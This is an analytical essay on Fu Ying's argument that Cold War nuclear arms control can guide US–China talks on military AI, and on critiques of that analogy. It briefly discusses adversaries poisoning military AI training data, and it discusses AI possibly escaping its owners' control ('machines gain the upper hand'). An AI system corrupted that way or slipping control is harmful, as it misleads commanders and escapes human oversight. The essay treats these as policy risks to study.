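# Fu Ying on Cold War nuclear stability as a model for US–China dialogue on military AI

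## Fu Ying and Cold War nuclear stability

Fu Ying, a retired Chinese diplomat, argues that China and the United States should handle military artificial intelligence (AI) roughly as the United States and the Soviet Union came to handle nuclear weapons, as a shared danger that rivals have to discuss. Military AI covers weapons and supporting systems in which software does work such as finding or selecting targets. Over about four decades, the United States and the Soviet Union moved from an open arms race to a rivalry with rules, and strategists developed a theory of why some rules made war less likely. China and the United States can draw on that theory, but they have not been through a similar history with each other.

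Fu joined the foreign ministry in 1978 and served with the UN peacekeeping mission in Cambodia in 1992, according to her official biography, CISS's *FU Ying*. She was later ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and the United Kingdom. Peking University's *FU Ying* (2019) lists her as vice foreign minister from 2009 to 2013 and chair of the legislature's Foreign Affairs Committee from 2013 to 2017. She is now Founding Chair of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, a title she still used in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, an essay from September 2025 or later. Foreign readers treat her as informed because she spent decades in China's foreign policy system, and as unofficial because what she says from a university post does not commit the government. A 2019 report by Stanford's Hoover Institution,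 quoted in the Wikipedia entry *Fu Ying*, called her the "senior figure in a growing number of US–China interactions". Her unofficial status does not make her independent, though. A vice minister of the Communist Party's International Department gave the keynote at CISS's security forum in 2025, as the forum's supporter CUSEF (2025) reported, and Fu's own essay credits Xi Jinping's diplomatic thought for China's approach to AI. Her statements are better evidence of what Beijing is willing to discuss than of what agreements it would sign.

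### What strategic stability means

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for new weapons. *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, a Brookings essay by a Chinese technical expert, uses nearly the same definition. Strategists call the lack of incentive to strike first crisis stability, and the lack of incentive to build more weapons arms-race stability. Both depend on second-strike forces, which are nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and hit back.

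An example with invented numbers shows why. Two rivals have 100 missiles each, and losses range from 0 (peace) to 100 (destruction as a country). If all the missiles are in the open at known sites, a surprise attack destroys 95 of the other side's missiles, and the remaining five inflict a loss of 10 on the attacker. The country attacked loses 100. In a crisis, one government estimates the probability that the other is about to attack as *p*. Waiting has an expected loss of 100*p* and striking first has a loss of 10, so striking first is the smaller loss once *p* exceeds 0.1.

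So a one-in-ten suspicion is enough. The other government can make the same calculation and knows that its rival can too, so it becomes more suspicious, which gives the first government more to fear. This can happen even if neither wants a war. The American economist Thomas Schelling described this spiral in 1960 as the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

If each side puts half its missiles on submarines that the other cannot find, at least 50 survive any attack, and retaliation with them inflicts a loss of, say, 95 on the attacker. Striking first then makes sense only if *p* is above 0.95, which is close to certainty. A government that sees something odd on its radar can therefore wait for a second report.

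The same logic applies to building missiles. When forces are exposed, extra missiles on one side leave the other with fewer surviving missiles, so it has to build more in response. When forces are safe at sea, extra missiles add little advantage. Missile defense complicates this because it can make striking first less damaging to the attacker. If one side in the exposed example has interceptors that can stop five missiles, its losses from striking first fall from 10 to 0. Real governments do not decide by such arithmetic, and the example leaves out accidents and unauthorized launches. But it explains why arms controllers worried about missile defenses as well as missiles.

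In China, "strategic stability" also has a looser sense. The Brookings essay describes one school of Chinese scholars who use it to mean the overall stability of relations between states, with nuclear weapons as one factor among many, and says this view is influential among foreign policy practitioners. *Harvard expert on behavioral arms control, China-US ties at Xiangshan Forum* (Xu, 2026), a report for a Chinese state news site, uses the phrase this way to describe the China–US relationship as a whole. An American and a Chinese official who both endorse "strategic stability" may therefore have agreed to little.

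### From arms race to managed rivalry

Fu briefly describes how the Soviet Union and the United States moved from an arms race, through years of scholarly debate and prolonged negotiation, to arms control and verification. Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use, and verification means the methods each party uses to check that the other is keeping to those limits.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. For the next thirteen years, it and the United States built nuclear weapons with almost no agreed restraints. In October 1962, Soviet missiles in Cuba brought them close to war, and messages between the two leaders took hours to get through. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow, which began working that August. The hotline is the standard example of a confidence-building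 measure, a step that lowers the risk of misreading the other side without limiting any weapon.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and all parties promised to pursue disarmament talks in good faith. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out much of the text together, over the objections of some of their own allies, which gave them practice in cooperating on a shared concern. China did not join until 1992.

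The superpowers next negotiated limits on their own arsenals. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969, and in May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country to two missile-defense sites. The treaty followed the same logic as the interceptor example above. Each side left itself open to retaliation so that the other had less reason to fear for its deterrent.

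Earlier proposals had failed over verification because Moscow would not accept inspectors on its soil. SALT avoided this problem by limiting things that satellites could count, such as silos and submarine launch tubes. The two governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or conceal launchers from them, and they set up a standing commission to hear complaints. They did not agree to on-site inspection of missile bases until the intermediate-range missile treaty of December 1987, or to deep cuts in long-range forces until the START treaty of July 1991.

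The first limits on long-range missiles came in 1972, almost 23 years after the first Soviet bomb and close to ten years after the Cuban missile crisis. The arms race continued after that. SALT froze the number of launchers but did not limit warheads, and both sides went on fitting several warheads to each missile.

American, Soviet and other scientists began talking well before their governments were ready to. They first met in July 1957 in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village that gave the Pugwash Conferences their name. They came as private individuals, though many of them advised their governments. During the 1960s, American participants tried to persuade Soviet colleagues that missile defenses would feed the arms race. Soviet leaders at first found this argument perverse, and Premier Alexei Kosygin rejected it when the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, made it in June 1967. Five years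 later, Moscow signed the ABM Treaty. It is hard to say how much Pugwash contributed to that change, since the Soviet Union also had an obvious interest in avoiding a costly defense race with a richer opponent.

### Why Washington and Beijing have no equivalent

The United States and China never built anything like this. No treaty between them limits their nuclear forces, and they have no agreed verification or standing negotiation. They do have some limited measures, including a leaders' hotline and a June 1998 declaration that neither would target its nuclear weapons at the other, though no outsider can verify this. China's State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a government white paper, lists the declaration among China's contributions.

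China's first reason for staying out of US–Soviet style limits is that its arsenal is much smaller. According to the white paper, the countries with the largest arsenals must first make "drastic and substantive reductions", and the other nuclear powers should join "when conditions are ripe". China had about 290 warheads in 2019 (Zhang 2026, *China's Nuclear Buildup*), while the United States and Russia each had several thousand. A treaty with equal ceilings would have encouraged an enormous Chinese buildup, and one that froze existing numbers would have legally bound China to a much smaller arsenal than theirs.

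A small nuclear force also depends partly on secrecy to survive. According to the Brookings essay, China relied for years on "quantitative ambiguity". It did not disclose how many weapons it had, so no attacker could be confident of destroying them all. The open counting that SALT required would have removed that protection. Beijing instead offers transparency about its intentions, above all its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Washington gives this offer little weight, largely because American planners cannot verify a pledge.

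Chinese specialists' most forceful objection concerns missile defense. A US first strike would leave China so few weapons that a modest number of interceptors could stop them. The 1972 bargain worked because the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted that they were vulnerable. The Brookings essay criticizes the United States for never firmly accepting mutual vulnerability with China, partly out of concern that a China secure in its deterrent would be bolder with conventional forces. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox.

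China's recent nuclear buildup complicates all of these arguments. Zhang estimates that China now has about 620 warheads, reports about 320 new silos for long-range missiles since 2020, and cites a Pentagon projection of more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. Some US officials and analysts see the buildup as a bid for parity or a way to coerce neighbors. Zhang, working from Chinese-language sources, concludes that China acted mainly out of fear that its old force could not survive an American attack. That fits the program's earlier history, when China shaped its force around whichever country its leaders saw as the main enemy. Still, the argument that China's arsenal is too small to count weakens as the arsenal grows.

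If Zhang is right, this is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. The United States builds defenses, now including the Golden Dome system with interceptors in space, and China adds missiles so that some will get through. American worry about those missiles then makes it harder to agree on limits with Russia. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists this worry, along with the war in Ukraine, among the main factors that obstructed an extension of New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range forces. Talking helps most when both sides are acting out of fear. If one side is building weapons to coerce the other, reassurance may only make that easier. Much of the American argument about China is over which of these is the case.

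### The record of US–China nuclear talks

US–China nuclear contacts go back to the 1980s, and the Brookings essay gives the Chinese account of why they kept failing. In the early 1990s, China showed American nuclear scientists around its weapons laboratory and test site. Washington had signaled that it would host a return visit in Nevada but then refused. An exchange between the two countries' weapons laboratories began in the mid-1990s and collapsed after the Cox Report, a 1999 congressional inquiry, accused China of stealing warhead designs. A conference series on arms control ran from 1998 to 2016, but after 2001 the Bush administration asked the organizers to drop strategic stability from the agenda. The essay also briefly mentions American organizers' complaint that their Chinese counterparts were not proactive enough.

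On November 6, 2023, US and Chinese officials met in Washington for an arms control consultation, which The Post's *China halts nuclear arms talks with US* (2024) described as the first formal dialogue on the subject in almost five years. No second round followed, and on July 17, 2024, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian announced that China would "hold off" on further consultations. The ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024), gives US arms sales to Taiwan as the reason. Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, lists the packages that Washington had approved since the November meeting, including $300 million in F-16 parts and $360 million in drones and loitering munitions, both in June 2024. The State Department replied that linking the two subjects "undermines strategic stability".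 Disputes of this kind need not stop nuclear talks, since the superpowers negotiated SALT while the United States was fighting in Vietnam against a government that Moscow armed.

By late 2026 there had been some movement but no negotiation. New START expired in February, leaving the largest arsenals without limits for the first time in half a century (Zhang, *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen*, 2026). In September US officials told the *Wall Street Journal* they had been talking quietly with China about its arsenal and an alleged Chinese nuclear test in 2020. CNN then reported that China had proposed reciprocal visits to weapons laboratories, an idea similar to the one that failed in the 1990s. Senior Chinese officials denied the report (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization*, 2026).

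On November 19 Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen. Their joint text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but sets no limits or timetable. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts before it will engage in arms control. The condition was in the white paper only a year earlier, so China's position may have shifted, or the speech may just have been short. According to Life.ru's *Ушаков* (2026), a Kremlin aide said the following week that the three foreign ministries would continue the work.

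### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I, and unofficial talks between experts and former officials Track II. The November 2023 consultation was Track I. Pugwash was Track II, though it began before the term existed. In November 2026, NTI, an American nonprofit working on nuclear risks, reported another Track II meeting, in Beijing, where former senior US officials and Chinese counterparts discussed how to prevent accidental or unauthorized nuclear use.

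Participants in Track II dialogues can float an idea without binding anyone, and they can keep meeting when governments have stopped. But they cannot make their governments act on what they discuss. One Chinese interpretation in the Brookings essay is that the Americans who attend nuclear dialogues tend to favor strategic stability but cannot stop Washington from building weapons that undermine it. Track II also depends on governments, since participants need visas and permission to speak. In September 2018 the United States imposed sanctions, including visa bans, on the Chinese military's Equipment Development Department and its leaders over purchases of Russian arms. The department and its units had been an important source of expertise for dialogues on strategic stability. In October 2019 the Brookings Institution and CISS began an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security.

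## What Fu Ying argues and what she takes from the nuclear precedent

On November 21, 2019, the month after the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began, Fu spoke at the New Economy Forum in Beijing alongside Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The session was about AI's challenge to humanity in general, and she did not discuss weapons. She mentioned the Cold War only briefly, saying that the United States and the Soviet Union went through many crises, some of which could have destroyed mankind, before they reached "an arrangement for self-restraint and coexistence". With more now at stake, she asked, "Do we need bigger crises to help us find the right path?" Her remarks were published as *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity* (2019).

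The question is rhetorical, but it has no easy answer. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree even on a hotline until after the Cuban Missile Crisis. If fear taught them restraint, China and the United States may lack the motive, because they have never frightened each other in the same way. Fu hopes they can learn from those earlier crises instead. Some people in Beijing were already trying. In *The Future Has Come. Cooperation Hasn’t*, An (2019) described Chinese scholars of US relations "cramming themselves" with the lessons of the US–Soviet contest and the effects of new technology. An was an adjunct fellow at CISS.

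Fu also said that American fear of China's ambitions came partly from misreading the AI development plan that Beijing issued in July 2017. The plan aimed to make China a major center of AI innovation by 2030, which she said Americans had taken to mean the only center. She conceded that China should publish better translations and correct misunderstandings faster. Dialogue is a good way to correct a misreading, but an American official could read the plan correctly and still worry, because it also aimed to put China at the forefront of AI theory, technology and applications by 2030.

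Earlier in 2019, Fu had written more directly about military power in a paper on AI and international relations. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019) quotes it several times. She wanted to limit the discussion to existing AI, meaning systems built on computing power, algorithms and large amounts of data. She argued that a country's technological lead in AI would quickly become an overwhelming battlefield advantage. But she also thought the extent and form of AI's military effects were very uncertain, and warned that governments that looked at only one part of the problem might build "a new Maginot line", a reference to the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

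These two views are in tension with her later case for restraint. The superpowers could stop at some number of missiles because more would have gained them little. If a lead in AI brings an overwhelming advantage, there may be no such stopping point, and the country ahead has the most to lose from agreeing to stop. The Association was more pessimistic than Fu. It expected an "algorithm race" like the US–Soviet arms race, but thought an agreement to control algorithms was unlikely while relations between the major powers were so poor.

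### Rules for weapons that Fu expects to exist

Fu turned to the subject of weapons in December 2020, when she and John Allen wrote separate essays for Noema Magazine about the first three rounds of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Allen, a retired US Marine general, was then president of Brookings. The essays appeared under one title, *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020), and Fu's contains no comparison with the Cold War or nuclear weapons.

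Some experts want a blanket ban on developing weapons that can find and kill people on their own. Fu replied that a global consensus on a ban would be hard to reach, that negotiations would drag on, and that at the current pace of development the militarization of AI was "all but inevitable". She therefore proposed that countries require AI-enabled weapons to comply with existing international law and work together to prevent the risks.

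The UN Charter allows a state to use force only in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. Fu added that force used in self-defense must be commensurate with the attack or threat. International humanitarian law governs how states fight. Its principle of distinction requires them to tell military targets from civilian ones, and its principle of proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. China and the United States have already accepted these rules, so appealing to them doesn't require negotiating a treaty first.

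Fu also bases her case for human control on what the law already requires of an attacker. Judging whether civilian harm is excessive means weighing unlike things, and she doubted that a weapons platform could tell which attacks are "necessary, appropriate and balanced". She therefore argues that human commanders must keep the initiative and that countries need to agree on a minimum level of human involvement. People who think machines should never take a human life can accept this conclusion, as can generals who only want to stay within the law.

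Fu's claim that this is "inevitable" is weaker. She supports it with little more than the speed of AI development, and the outcome depends partly on what governments decide. In 1995 states agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before armies had deployed them widely. But those lasers had a narrow use, and few generals thought they needed them. AI can improve almost everything an armed force does, so Fu is probably right that a total ban was unachievable. That doesn't rule out a ban on one particular use, and her own half allows for "off-limits areas".

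### Three hazards and five grades

Fu named three hazards of AI-enabled weapons. The first is technical defects, which may leave an attacker unable to keep a strike within its intended range, so that it kills civilians or escalates the conflict. She was uncertain whether existing AI could reliably distinguish civilian from military targets and limit collateral damage.

Her second hazard is bad data. Machine-learning systems learn from examples, so biased examples produce biased recommendations. An adversary can also corrupt the examples on purpose, which engineers call data poisoning. Fu described a case in which another country contaminates a training dataset, the system then supplies false reconnaissance, and commanders deploy forces based on it. The third hazard, which she called the "ultimate challenge", is the difficulty of getting people and machines to work together. Machines lack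 human intuition, emotion and responsibility, and people often cannot tell why a system recommended what it did. She argued that in battle these deficiencies could magnify the risks and even escalate an international crisis.

All three can hurt the country that owns the weapon as well as its enemy. This is the strongest point in Fu's case, because a government can want fewer accidents without trusting its rival. She is mostly worried about weapons that do something nobody ordered, whereas in the missile example each side mainly feared that the other's weapons would work as designed. Poisoned data is the exception, since one government would be doing it to another deliberately, and an intelligence service might be reluctant to give up the option.

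Some of Fu's proposed remedies are more usable than others. She proposes that countries collect training data lawfully and in sufficient quantity, label it accurately and check it for tampering, which an armed force could turn into a procedure. She also proposes that they prohibit decision-support systems that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Taken literally, this might rule out every such system, because no one has shown that software is aware of responsibility. Fu presumably meant systems whose designers have made no provision for risk or for holding a person responsible for the outcome, but negotiators would have to make that explicit in a treaty.

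The Chinese participants made the most concrete proposal, which was to grade weapons by how autonomous they are. Fu listed five levels: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. The names resemble those on the engineering scale for self-driving cars, where a "conditional" system drives by itself but a person must take over when prompted. Fu presented the levels as a way to identify the human role at each one and manage the weapons accordingly. She did not define the levels for weapons or say which of them countries should forbid.

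A shared scale would still be useful. An American and a Chinese officer can both promise "human control" while one means that a person approves each target and the other means that a person can switch the system off. Agreed grades would at least expose the disagreement. But one weapon can fit several grades. A ship's air-defense system might wait for an operator's approval on a quiet day and fire by itself when many missiles arrive at once, so the grade would have to describe how a crew is using the weapon at a given moment.

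Fu ended by asking the two governments to start official discussions on international norms, exchange and translate relevant documents, and hold policy dialogues. She went further at a Tsinghua forum that month, where she said she hoped "a very inclusive international governance committee" would draw up norms, according to Zheng's news report *China-US relations*. In that speech she attributed the view that weaponization is inevitable to "experts", though she had stated it as her own in Noema.

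### Allen's warning about timing

The explicit Cold War comparison in the joint piece is Allen's, and he presented the nuclear build-up as a path to avoid. He wrote that China and the United States "need not revert" to the brinkmanship that led the superpowers to build ever-larger nuclear stockpiles. He thought a security dilemma was already growing as each country watched the other develop new AI-enabled weapons and tried to work out what they meant. The governments had no sustained dialogue to slow it down.

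Allen's main argument was that both countries could still agree on norms and confidence-building measures without giving up much, because in 2020 most AI-enabled weapons systems were immature and few were in wide use. Once armed forces have paid for a system and written it into their plans and doctrine, they resist giving it up. He contrasted AI with cybersecurity, where serious debate began only after the world had built its networks and attackers had exploited them. Fu agreed that there was "an important window of opportunity", but she did not explain why it would close.

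Nuclear history supports Allen's fear better than his hope. The superpowers negotiated late, and they spent more money and faced more danger as a result. But the delay also meant that by 1972 each side knew roughly what it was giving up. Governments that negotiate early have to restrain weapons whose value they cannot yet judge, and Fu's 2019 paper stressed how uncertain that value was. A cautious defense ministry may well prefer to wait. Allen's argument also weakens with each system that enters service, so the opportunity he described may have passed by 2026.

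### The nuclear precedent in the 2025 essay

Fu gives a fuller account of the precedent in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, an essay in the Autumn 2025 issue (No. 32) of *Horizons*, the journal of a think tank called the Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development (CIRSD). Parts of the essay seem to be older, because her account of US policy stops in May 2023 while her list of Chinese measures runs to September 2025. When she complains that "the sitting U.S. administration" shows little willingness to discuss AI governance with China, she could mean Joe Biden's or Donald Trump's.

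Much of the essay discusses *The Age of AI*, the 2021 book by Kissinger, Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, dean of the college of computing at MIT, but Fu does not attribute her account of nuclear history to the book. During the Cold War, Fu writes, both superpowers raced to build weapons that could annihilate humankind while claiming that the build-up was necessary to prevent war. She calls this a "paradoxical cycle" that continuously raised the risk of conflict. She counts Kissinger among the scholars whose debates helped bring about arms control and verification, but she considers the more important result to be a consensus among the major powers that they had to avoid nuclear war at all costs.

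Fu credits debate, negotiation and consensus with keeping the peace. Her account leaves out missile submarines, which reduced the danger whether or not the superpowers were talking. Many strategists would say that mutual vulnerability kept the peace. Gardels's view in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* is closer to Fu's. He attributes the absence of nuclear war to the confidence each superpower gained about the other's intentions and capabilities through direct contact between leaders and the openness that arms control brought.

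If talking produced the nuclear restraint, China and the United States can use the same method with any dangerous technology. But if the submarines produced it, the two countries would first need to find something in military AI that makes striking first as futile as it became with nuclear weapons, and Fu does not suggest what that might be. Both probably mattered. The Soviet Union changed its mind on missile defense after years of American argument, but it was accepting a fact about weapons.

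The consensus against nuclear war that Fu values is also harder to transfer to military AI than she allows. Nuclear war was a single event that everyone could picture and no one wanted, but military AI covers everything from sorting supply orders to choosing targets, and governments want much of it. A comparable consensus would have to be about something narrower, such as avoiding a conflict that escalates because a machine did something no commander intended. The hazards she described in 2020 suggest this example, but she has not proposed it as the counterpart of nuclear war.

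### Where she reports that the parallel fails

The differences between AI and nuclear weapons that Fu describes in the essay come from Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher. She presents these differences as why the three men are concerned about AI's military use, and she does not dispute them.

The first difference is that AI is opaque. A system can reach a correct conclusion without showing how, so even its owners may be unable to say what it will do in a new situation. The second is that AI leaves no physical trace. Making and deploying a conventional or nuclear weapon leaves signs that others can detect, whereas people can develop and run AI programs, as Fu summarizes the book, "anywhere a network-connected computer exists". This makes international oversight extremely difficult. Satellites could count missile silos for SALT, but two drones could look identical from above, or even on a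 workbench, even if only one needs an operator's approval to fire.

Fu argues that AI may raise military capabilities beyond what people can follow, making it harder for each side to anticipate the other's intentions and making miscalculation and escalation more likely. Autonomous offensive weapons would make this worse. Many states have pledged not to deploy lethal autonomous weapons, she writes, but development is so secret and unpredictable that no one can be sure such weapons will not spread. She adds that AI and cyber weapons have no strategic framework comparable to the one for nuclear arms.

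By Fu's account, Kissinger and his co-authors think governments neither can nor should halt the technology, but they call for a strategic framework even more sophisticated than the nuclear one. They would begin modestly, with talks at several levels to give the two countries a shared vocabulary and a better sense of each other's red lines. They argue that absolute trust is impossible but some mutual understanding is achievable. *Book Review* (Glenn, 2023), written for the US Army War College's press, also lists the need for international agreements among the book's primary themes, so Fu has not exaggerated this side of the book to suit her case.

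Fu also criticizes the book for drawing mostly on Western thought and history, paying little attention to developing countries, and raising more questions than it answers. The last criticism applies to her own essay too. She reports that AI leaves nothing to inspect but does not say how anyone would check an agreement about it.

Fu also writes that AI "does not reflect, fear, or forgive" and cannot go through the moral reckoning that leads people to reject war after seeing suffering, so she concludes that handing it risky decisions is dangerous. She does not connect this point to nuclear deterrence, but deterrence works only if the person deciding fears retaliation. A commander who passes part of that decision to software is relying on its designers to have built in a substitute for that fear. The absence of fear is arguably a deeper difference from the nuclear case than the missing physical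 traces, because it would remain even if inspectors could see everything.

### The Paris remarks and a third danger

At a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, Fu spoke about AI safety in general and did not use the nuclear comparison. CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) summarizes her answers on a panel with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the American scholar Alondra Nelson. She said people in China mostly see safety on two levels, the risks of using AI now and the risks of its future development, and she added geopolitical interference as a third. She described technological innovation and China–US relations as two lines on a graph, the first rising steeply and the second falling, that had now crossed.

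She also recalled telling Kissinger and Schmidt in 2019 that if countries stay at odds and use advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". The sentence is not in the remarks CISS published from her notes for the November 2019 session, so she may have said it in discussion or on another occasion. *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), the newspaper version of the Paris speech, links the exchange to a different conference, the China Development Forum.

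Whatever its origin, the line changes the argument. In the Cold War, the danger lay between two governments, and a warhead could not benefit from their quarrel. Fu now describes AI as a possible third party to the rivalry. If she is right, China and the United States have a common interest that the superpowers never had, since either could win the contest and still lose control of the AI it had built. This danger is more speculative than a misdirected strike, and raising it is hard to reconcile with her advice in 2019 to discuss only the AI that already exists.

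### Reading a former official

Fu's texts follow Chinese government positions closely. In the 2025 essay she lists Beijing's initiatives at length and without criticism, including position papers on military AI from December 2021 and on AI ethics from November 2022. Her wording also overlaps with official wording. In 2020 she wrote that the challenges of AI are common to humanity and that one or two countries cannot solve them alone. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls AI governance "a common task faced by all countries". Her version came first, so she may have influenced the official line, or both may draw on phrases that Chinese diplomats have long used.

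Fu blames only the United States for the difficulty of cooperating. In Paris she said that consistent US efforts to block China's technological progress had poisoned the atmosphere for cooperation. In the 2025 essay she gives "certain current U.S. policies" as her example of narrow self-interest and warns against a "Cold War mentality", a stock phrase in Chinese diplomacy. That warning is largely compatible with her recommending a Cold War achievement as a model, since she rejects the rivalry but admires the rules that ended its worst phase. But those rules came from two governments that each changed course, and she asks mainly the United States to change. The essay also weakens her complaint that Washington shows little interest in engaging China on AI governance, because she later counts dialogues with the United States among China's accomplishments.

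She says nothing in these texts about what the Chinese military is doing with AI. The only military AI program she names in the 2025 essay is American, a Pentagon project whose software beat experienced fighter pilots in simulated combat. A retired vice minister could hardly discuss Chinese programs in public, but the omission means that her account of the shared danger describes only the American arsenal. She also doesn't say whether China would accept limits on its own systems.

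For these reasons, Fu would be expected to praise Chinese policy in any case, so readers can learn little from her praise. They can learn more from her concessions that China communicates its plans poorly, that a total ban on AI weapons is unrealistic, and that few people see much promise in China–US cooperation on AI. Her practical proposals are also informative. She asks for common norms, grades of autonomy, better data practices and official talks, all of which a government could accept without allowing foreign inspections. China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first doesn't require inspections either. Fu praises the superpowers for establishing verification, but she has not proposed any for AI.

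## Whether the nuclear comparison holds for AI

Defenders and critics of the nuclear comparison mostly agree on how AI differs from warheads, but they disagree about what those differences rule out. A treaty limiting weapons depends on many more conditions than talks about avoiding accidents, so a difference that makes a treaty impossible may hardly affect the talks.

### The case for the precedent

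The best-known defense of the comparison is *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), by Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. They argue that the United States and the Soviet Union found "islands of shared interests" while racing for superiority. Neither wanted other countries to get the bomb. Each could become a victim if terrorists seized a weapon on the other's soil, so the two countries told each other how they guarded their arsenals. They also stopped testing in the atmosphere to protect their own citizens from fallout.

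Kissinger and Allison did not want to copy everything from the nuclear age. They compared failed nuclear schemes with proposals to pause AI, abolish it or put a world body in charge of it. In 1946, for example, Washington proposed handing its bombs to a UN authority if all other countries agreed not to build any, but the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the plan. Because great powers do not give up a technology that a rival may use against them, the two men recommended a smaller first step, which was a private conversation between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, with scientists from both countries preparing the next round.

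Chris Meserole, who helped set up the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, gave a reason for starting with only two countries. At a January 2025 event, transcribed as Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States* (2025), he called AI "very dissimilar" from nuclear technology in many ways, but said that norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had begun between two powers and then "percolated out". The history only partly fits this account. The UN General Assembly unanimously backed an Irish proposal for a nonproliferation treaty in 1961, seven years before the treaty opened for signature, but the treaty could not go ahead until Washington and Moscow agreed on its wording.

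In Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a written exchange among dialogue members from late 2025, Colin Kahl addressed the worry that US–China relations are now too hostile for cooperation. Kahl, a former US undersecretary of defense who has led the American team in the dialogue, recalled that the superpowers cooperated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and on limiting their own arsenals "even at the height of the Cold War". The treaty supports his point because it opened for signature seven weeks before Soviet tanks entered Prague. The 1972 agreements on limiting arsenals are weaker evidence because they came during a thaw. When hostility peaked again in late 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on missiles in Europe.

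R. David Edelman of MIT, another participant, said in Brookings' July podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, had written in the Sisson exchange that rebuilding basic trust was the only viable path. Nuclear history supports Edelman's view. The SALT negotiators relied on satellites because neither government trusted the other.

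But the common interest has to exist already, since verification cannot create one, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. Fu's 2019 paper leaned toward the view that a lead in advanced AI would be lasting and decisive. A government that expects this has little reason to let its rival see what it is doing.

### The case against it

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, criticize the comparison in a Chinese article whose title means *Crossing the Nuclear Analogy Trap*. One of the two errors they identify is treating AI and nuclear technology as the same kind of "disruptive technology". Each stood out from the other technologies of its time, but that does not make them alike. Nuclear technology came out of secret laboratories and has a limited range of uses, whereas AI grows through open sharing of code, and its value depends on people applying it in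 many fields. Su and Jia think AI is closer to solar power or electricity, and they cite Fu's 2019 paper for the comparison with electricity. They fear that governments that think of AI as a bomb will restrict it and lose much of its benefit.

The other is the "Cold War error". The United States and the Soviet Union barely traded, and each led a bloc. China and the United States depend on each other economically in a world with several centers of power, and Su and Jia deny that their rivalry is zero-sum. They also think the comparison is harmful because it feeds the idea of a race that someone must win, and they accuse American hawks of promoting it for that purpose. The comparison may also lead countries that remember how the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted latecomers to rush to develop AI before any rules are set.

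Much of this does not apply to Fu's use of the precedent. Su and Jia mainly argue against nuclear-style control of AI as a whole, while Fu wants two governments to discuss weapons. The contrast with the Cold War can even support her. If two powers with almost no trade and a more hostile rivalry managed to cooperate, two that need each other should find it easier. But interdependence also gives each government more ways to hurt the other. Xiao said at the January 2025 Brookings event that new sanctions made the dialogue harder to hold.

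*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases, preprints and the web for works in English, then followed up their references. She sorted the results into four areas: the early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The works repeatedly list the same differences between AI and nuclear technology: AI is software, it changes fast, private companies lead its development, and no event has produced agreement about its dangers as Hiroshima did for the bomb.

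Hatz finds that scholars use the comparison in three ways that do not require close similarity. They borrow concepts such as deterrence and stability, draw warnings from past failures, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. One warning comes from the 1946 plan, which the Soviet Union saw as a way to lock in American dominance. For the same reason, a rival will probably reject any AI proposal that freezes one country's lead.

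She studied how researchers use the comparison, so her findings don't show whether its lessons work. She selected works that already used it, which probably tilts her sample toward favorable views of it. She also left out proposals to extend existing law to AI-enabled weapons, the approach Fu took in 2020.

### Checking compliance

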